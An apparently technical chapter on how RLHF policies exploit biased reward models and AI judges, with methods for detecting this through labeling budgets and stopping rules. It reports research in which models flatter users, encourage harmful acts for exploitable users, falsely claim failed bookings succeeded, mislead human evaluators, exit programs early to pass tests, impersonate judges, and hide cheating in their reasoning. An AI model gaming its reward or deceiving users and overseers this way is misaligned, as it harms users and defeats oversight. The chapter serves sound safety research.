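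Both checks track average quality, which can keep rising while training amplifies a rare harmful trait. A developer therefore has to test for such traits separately and may need to stop training sooner.

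## When judge bias becomes a safety problem, and how to catch it

Judge bias becomes a safety problem when the judge's scores correlate with a harmful trait that can't be detected from average quality. Flattery, invented evidence and encouragement of a dangerous plan can all be such traits, because they can make an answer more persuasive and may be too rare to change the average much.

### How a weak correlation grows

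The Gaussian formula for quality in the last section also applies to any other trait of an answer. If a trait has correlation ρ with the proxy reward under the starting policy, optimizing to a KL of K moves the trait's average by ρ√(2K) standard deviations. Suppose the correlation with the proxy is 0.5 for quality and 0.05 for flattery, and an answer is harmful when its flattery is more than three standard deviations above the original average.

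| K | Gain in quality (standard deviations) | Shift in flattery (standard deviations) | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.19% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.26% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.62% |

Picking the best of 20 answers requires a KL of about 2, and a developer who stops there can probably ignore this bias. At a KL of 50, harmful answers are more than four times as common as at the start, but average quality would barely change. Even if every harmful answer were 10 standard deviations worse, the extra ones would lower the average by only 0.05 standard deviations.

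Many harms are either present or absent, and a near-zero correlation between such a harm and the judge's scores does not show that the judge is safe to optimize against. Suppose one answer in 1,000 encourages a dangerous plan, and the judge scores such answers 0.2 standard deviations above the rest. The correlation is only 0.006. If scores are Gaussian with the same spread in both groups, optimization multiplies the odds of a dangerous answer by exp(0.2√(2K)), which is 1.5 at K = 2 and 7.4 at K = 50. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200 dangerous answers, which would require a random sample of about 200,000.

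A developer can make judge bias much easier to catch by choosing prompts that are likely to elicit the harmful behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief implied by the user's message, and measures it on prompts that imply one. A behavior that is rare across all prompts may be common on these. The developer can also write a harmful and a harmless version of the same answer and see which one the judge prefers. This shows the direction of the bias before training starts, although the policy may later learn a version of the harm that the developer didn't test.

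### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this kind of bias reached the public. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night, April 27, to limit the damage and began a full rollback the next day.

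The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

A second signal can easily have this effect. Suppose the main reward has a covariance of −0.1 with sycophancy and the user ratings have a covariance of +0.3. The combined reward favors sycophancy whenever the ratings have more than a third of the main reward's weight.

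OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval could not have revealed the problem, because training had partly optimized for approval.

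OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behavior problems even when the metrics look good. Narrower biases still reached released models. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this habit partly to a reward for a "nerdy" personality that scored metaphors about creatures too highly. The habit caused no drop in evaluation scores or jump in training metrics. It was harmless, but a harmful habit could have spread in the same way.

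### Harm confined to a few users

Earlier experiments showed that training on user ratings can cause harm that averages hide. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. After each round of training, they generated new conversations with the updated model and trained on those.

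In one setting, the user described a temptation such as drug use, and some users rated the model highly for encouraging it. When only 2% of users rated it this way, the model learned to recognize them from the description of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

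A random sample of 100 conversations would include two of these users on average, but would have a 13% chance of including none. Even if a developer found two harmful conversations in the sample, a 98% success rate might look acceptable. Breaking the results down by type of user would show that the model was failing nearly everyone in one group.

Williams and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in a travel-booking setting it replaced one harm with another. The booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted this. A model trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had succeeded, while one trained with it learned to talk users out of the trip. The filter recognized outright lies much more reliably than this subtler persuasion.

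Adding standard safety data helped even less. Even when safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behavior in the temptation setting hardly fell, although the model scored better on the public tests. The users were simulated and the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's size, and larger models may be better at inferring which users will reward them.

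### Evaluators who become less accurate

Monitoring relies on exact labels, but training can make those labels less exact. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and known correct answers. Thirty-five people each had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and ten programming students each had ten minutes to judge a program. They judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

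For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another against a reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluator error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
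| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so almost none of the higher approval reflected better answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Those who judged programs spent slightly more time on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

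When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The same expert with the same time limit may give accurate labels before training and poor ones after it, so a developer should recheck some of the labels much more slowly, using the answer key or the full test suite where one exists, to see whether the quick labels still agree.

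### From cheating to wider misalignment

A policy that learns to exploit its reward may also behave badly in unrelated situations. An Anthropic study from November 2025 reported this in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Anthropic had not released its training systems, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

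In both studies, the models first learned about three ways to cheat, such as ending a program with a success code before the tests run. They learned this either from the prompt, which asked them not to cheat, or from synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training. The researchers then trained them on programming problems where the cheats worked and tested them on unrelated questions and scenarios. Anthropic found misaligned behavior on these tests once the models had learned to cheat.

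The replication found cheating much more consistently than it found misalignment. The clearest case was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned about the cheats from documents. It behaved badly in 65% of trials on a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% on three others. Its overall misalignment score of 12.8% obscures this difference between tests.

Cheating may not explain all of the misalignment. A comparison run with the cheats disabled also drifted slightly toward misalignment, and for two of the four models the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. The evidence is enough to treat learned cheating as a warning sign, but not to predict how a particular model will generalize from it.

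Golechha and colleagues also found an unexpected drawback of the KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model cheated with or without the penalty, but with it, the model's written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem and less often discussed the cheat openly. They suspect this difference in reasoning explains why misalignment was lower with the penalty. A developer who uses a KL penalty therefore has reason to be more cautious about trusting the model's account of what it is doing.

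A model's written reasoning is still worth reading because it sometimes reveals a problem before the answers do. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. Measurements of a model's internal activations are less dependable so far. One detector was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code but did little better than chance on the programs Wen and colleagues studied. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehavior.

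### How fast a policy learns to exploit a judge

Experiments on math problems show the whole process, because researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers throughout training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers less and less closely.

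Some warning signs were visible even without correct answers to check against. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words made the exploitation spread faster. Showing the judge two solutions side by side had the same effect, so pairwise comparison alone does not protect against exploitation.

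In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the speed of judge hacking depends on the judge itself or on the capability gap between judge and policy. The study used GRPO without a KL penalty to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges saw each solution but no reference answer.

The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang tracked acceptance, while average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. The next table shows six of the combinations. Wang initially set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers, so the starting J is 0.8 minus the share of wrong answers accepted at the start. A judge can accept at most all correct answers, so the later J is at most 1 minus the share of wrong answers accepted at that later point.

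| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | J at start | Later J, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
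| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were mostly fluent, with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

To check whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The judges therefore don't explain why the smaller policy failed to improve, but they do explain its declines, since its accuracy stayed at 32% with exact rewards.

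The policy eventually exploited judges less if they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones at the start. The rank correlation was −0.69 between exploitation and a judge's initial AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge's size predicted exploitation well only within a model family. With the 0.5B policy, the three judges in the table with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

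The evidence on speed counts against the capability gap as the main cause. The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had a larger gap in the judge's favor than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, yet it reached the same level of exploitation 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations are too few to statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of judge quality, and the only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge fails sooner, but this doesn't settle the question because weakening a judge changes both its quality and the gap. Under either explanation, developers have reason to use the better judge.

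The study also shows that rising accuracy during training can be misleading. Accuracy on the sampled training answers rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four of these that Wang checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it was already most likely to give, and those were no more accurate than before. Developers should therefore measure progress on new prompts, using the sampling settings that users will get.

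### What to label during training

Kenton and colleagues note that a developer without correct answers can't identify the best point to stop. A developer can estimate it with the exact labels held back for later rounds, worth $1,000 at each of three checkpoints.

Random sampling alone can't reliably find rare harms on this budget. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing no case in n random answers is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 labels, costing $30,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Detecting an increase from the original 0.13% of harmful answers to the 0.62% in the first table would take even more labels, about 2,500 at each of two checkpoints.

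Labeling the highest-scoring answers helps catch harms that the judge heavily overrates. The last section described a flaw that appears in one answer in 1,000 and always gets a top score. If the developer draws 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and an expert labels only the top-scoring answer to each, those 15 labels have a 78% chance of catching the flaw, the same as 1,500 random labels. The best of 100 answers also roughly previews what the policy will produce after further training, so the expert may see an exploit before it spreads.

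This method hardly helps when the correlation is weak. In the flattery example, about 0.2% of the best-of-100 answers are harmful, compared with 0.13% of all answers. In such cases the developer needs a separate screen, a model instructed to look for one particular harm. Suppose the screen catches 80% of the harmful answers and flags 2% of all answers. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 answers, 4% of the flagged answers are harmful, and an expert has to check only 74 flagged answers for a 95% chance of confirming a case. Screening the 3,700 answers needed to get those 74 costs $185 at 5 cents each, and the expert labels cost $740.

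These methods can share a checkpoint's $1,000 as follows. The split is a starting guess.

| Answers to label | Exact labels | Cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers from the current policy | 60 | $600 | Average quality and J |
| Top-scoring answers out of 100 | 15 | $150 | Exploits that training is likely to amplify |
| Answers flagged by a harm screen | 20 | $250, including 1,000 screened answers | Rare harms that the screen recognizes |

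With the screen described above, checking 20 flagged answers at one checkpoint gives a 56% chance of confirming a harm that occurs in 1 in 1,000 answers. Checking 60 across all three checkpoints raises that chance to 91%. The tradeoff is a less precise win rate, with a standard error of 6.5 points instead of the 5 points from 100 random labels.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, list the harms that the judge might reward. Write matched examples of each, choose prompts that invite it, and record the judge's J on the starting policy's answers from the initial calibration sample.
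2. Keep the even spacing in √KL used to set the KL budget. For a budget of 3.1, that puts the checkpoints at a KL of about 0.3, 1.4 and 3.1.
3. At each checkpoint, generate fresh answers to new prompts and label them as in the table. Analyze the random labels separately, since the other two groups are deliberately unrepresentative.
4. Have the judge label the random answers too, and calculate its J again. Break the results down by type of user and prompt as far as the numbers allow.
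5. Apply stopping rules written before the run began.

The experts may need to see more than the final answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by their target: surface features of an answer, the reasoning behind it, the judge, or the tools and tests around it. An expert who sees only a finished program can't tell whether the model rewrote the test report, so the sample should include logs.

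### When to stop

A drop in J is an early warning, not proof, that training has gone wrong. With 60 random labels at a checkpoint and 200 in the initial calibration, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.3. J fell by more than that in three of the six combinations in the table from Wang, and may have in a fourth. But in 33 of 42 runs, the policy had begun to exploit the judge before accuracy on its training samples peaked. J is also a poor measure of how informative the rewards are. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 0-to-10 scale produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although its verdicts were not consistently more accurate.

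A developer might therefore adopt rules like these:

- If J has fallen by 0.3 or more, pause and buy more random labels before continuing.
- If the judge's win rate for the new policy has risen since the last checkpoint and the exact win rate has not, stop and return to the earlier checkpoint.
- If an expert confirms a severe harm, stop at once and search for similar answers, even if average quality is still improving.
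- If experienced testers say that something is wrong, find out what it is before release, whatever the metrics show.

The rule about a single severe harm is justified because even one case in a small random sample is strong evidence that the true rate is too high. If the true rate were an acceptable 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing any cases in 3,000 random answers would be 3%. A sample with no cases is much weaker evidence that the rate is acceptable. After 180 random labels without a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is still 1.7%.

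Checking three times also increases the chance of at least one false alarm, from 5% to 14% if the tests are independent and each is run at the 5% level. This is usually acceptable, because a false alarm requires only a pause and some extra labels, while a missed harm may reach users.

When nobody can supply reliable exact labels, developers can try to make the judge harder to exploit. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to write solutions and to criticize them, rewarding the critic for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak, so it mattered less when training stopped. The critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers don't know whether the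 method works for questions without a checkable answer, where developers would need it most.

### When a broad judge is the safer choice

Buying only exact labels can also be dangerous, because a small sample can miss rare situations. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 invites a dangerous answer. With $10,000, the developer can buy 1,000 exact labels. On average, one of these will be for such a prompt, but there is a 37% chance that none will be. The same money buys 200,000 judge labels, about 200 of them for such prompts. If the judge picks the safe answer 80% of the time, a reward model can learn from those labels to score the safe answer higher. A reward model trained on the exact labels may have no relevant example, which would make its score for the dangerous answer unreliable.

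Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback did better than human feedback on harmlessness, which gives this argument some indirect support. Both reward models used the same comparisons, so wider coverage can't explain the result. But the result does show that a judge can be good enough on safety questions to make its wider coverage useful.

The argument fails for any harm where the judge systematically prefers the dangerous answer, because 200 such labels are worse than none. The developer can check for this with a few dozen exact labels on prompts chosen to invite the harm. If the judge usually picks the safe answer, the developer should include its labels in the training data. Otherwise, the developer should use exact labels on those prompts first.

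A developer can also use a judge to flag harmful answers without using its verdicts as reward. The judge's bias then does less damage, because an expert checks each flagged answer and a false alarm wastes only one expert label. The developer should keep at least one such screen out of training. Once a screen's verdicts affect which answers get rewarded, training favors the harms it misses, as it did when the booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips.
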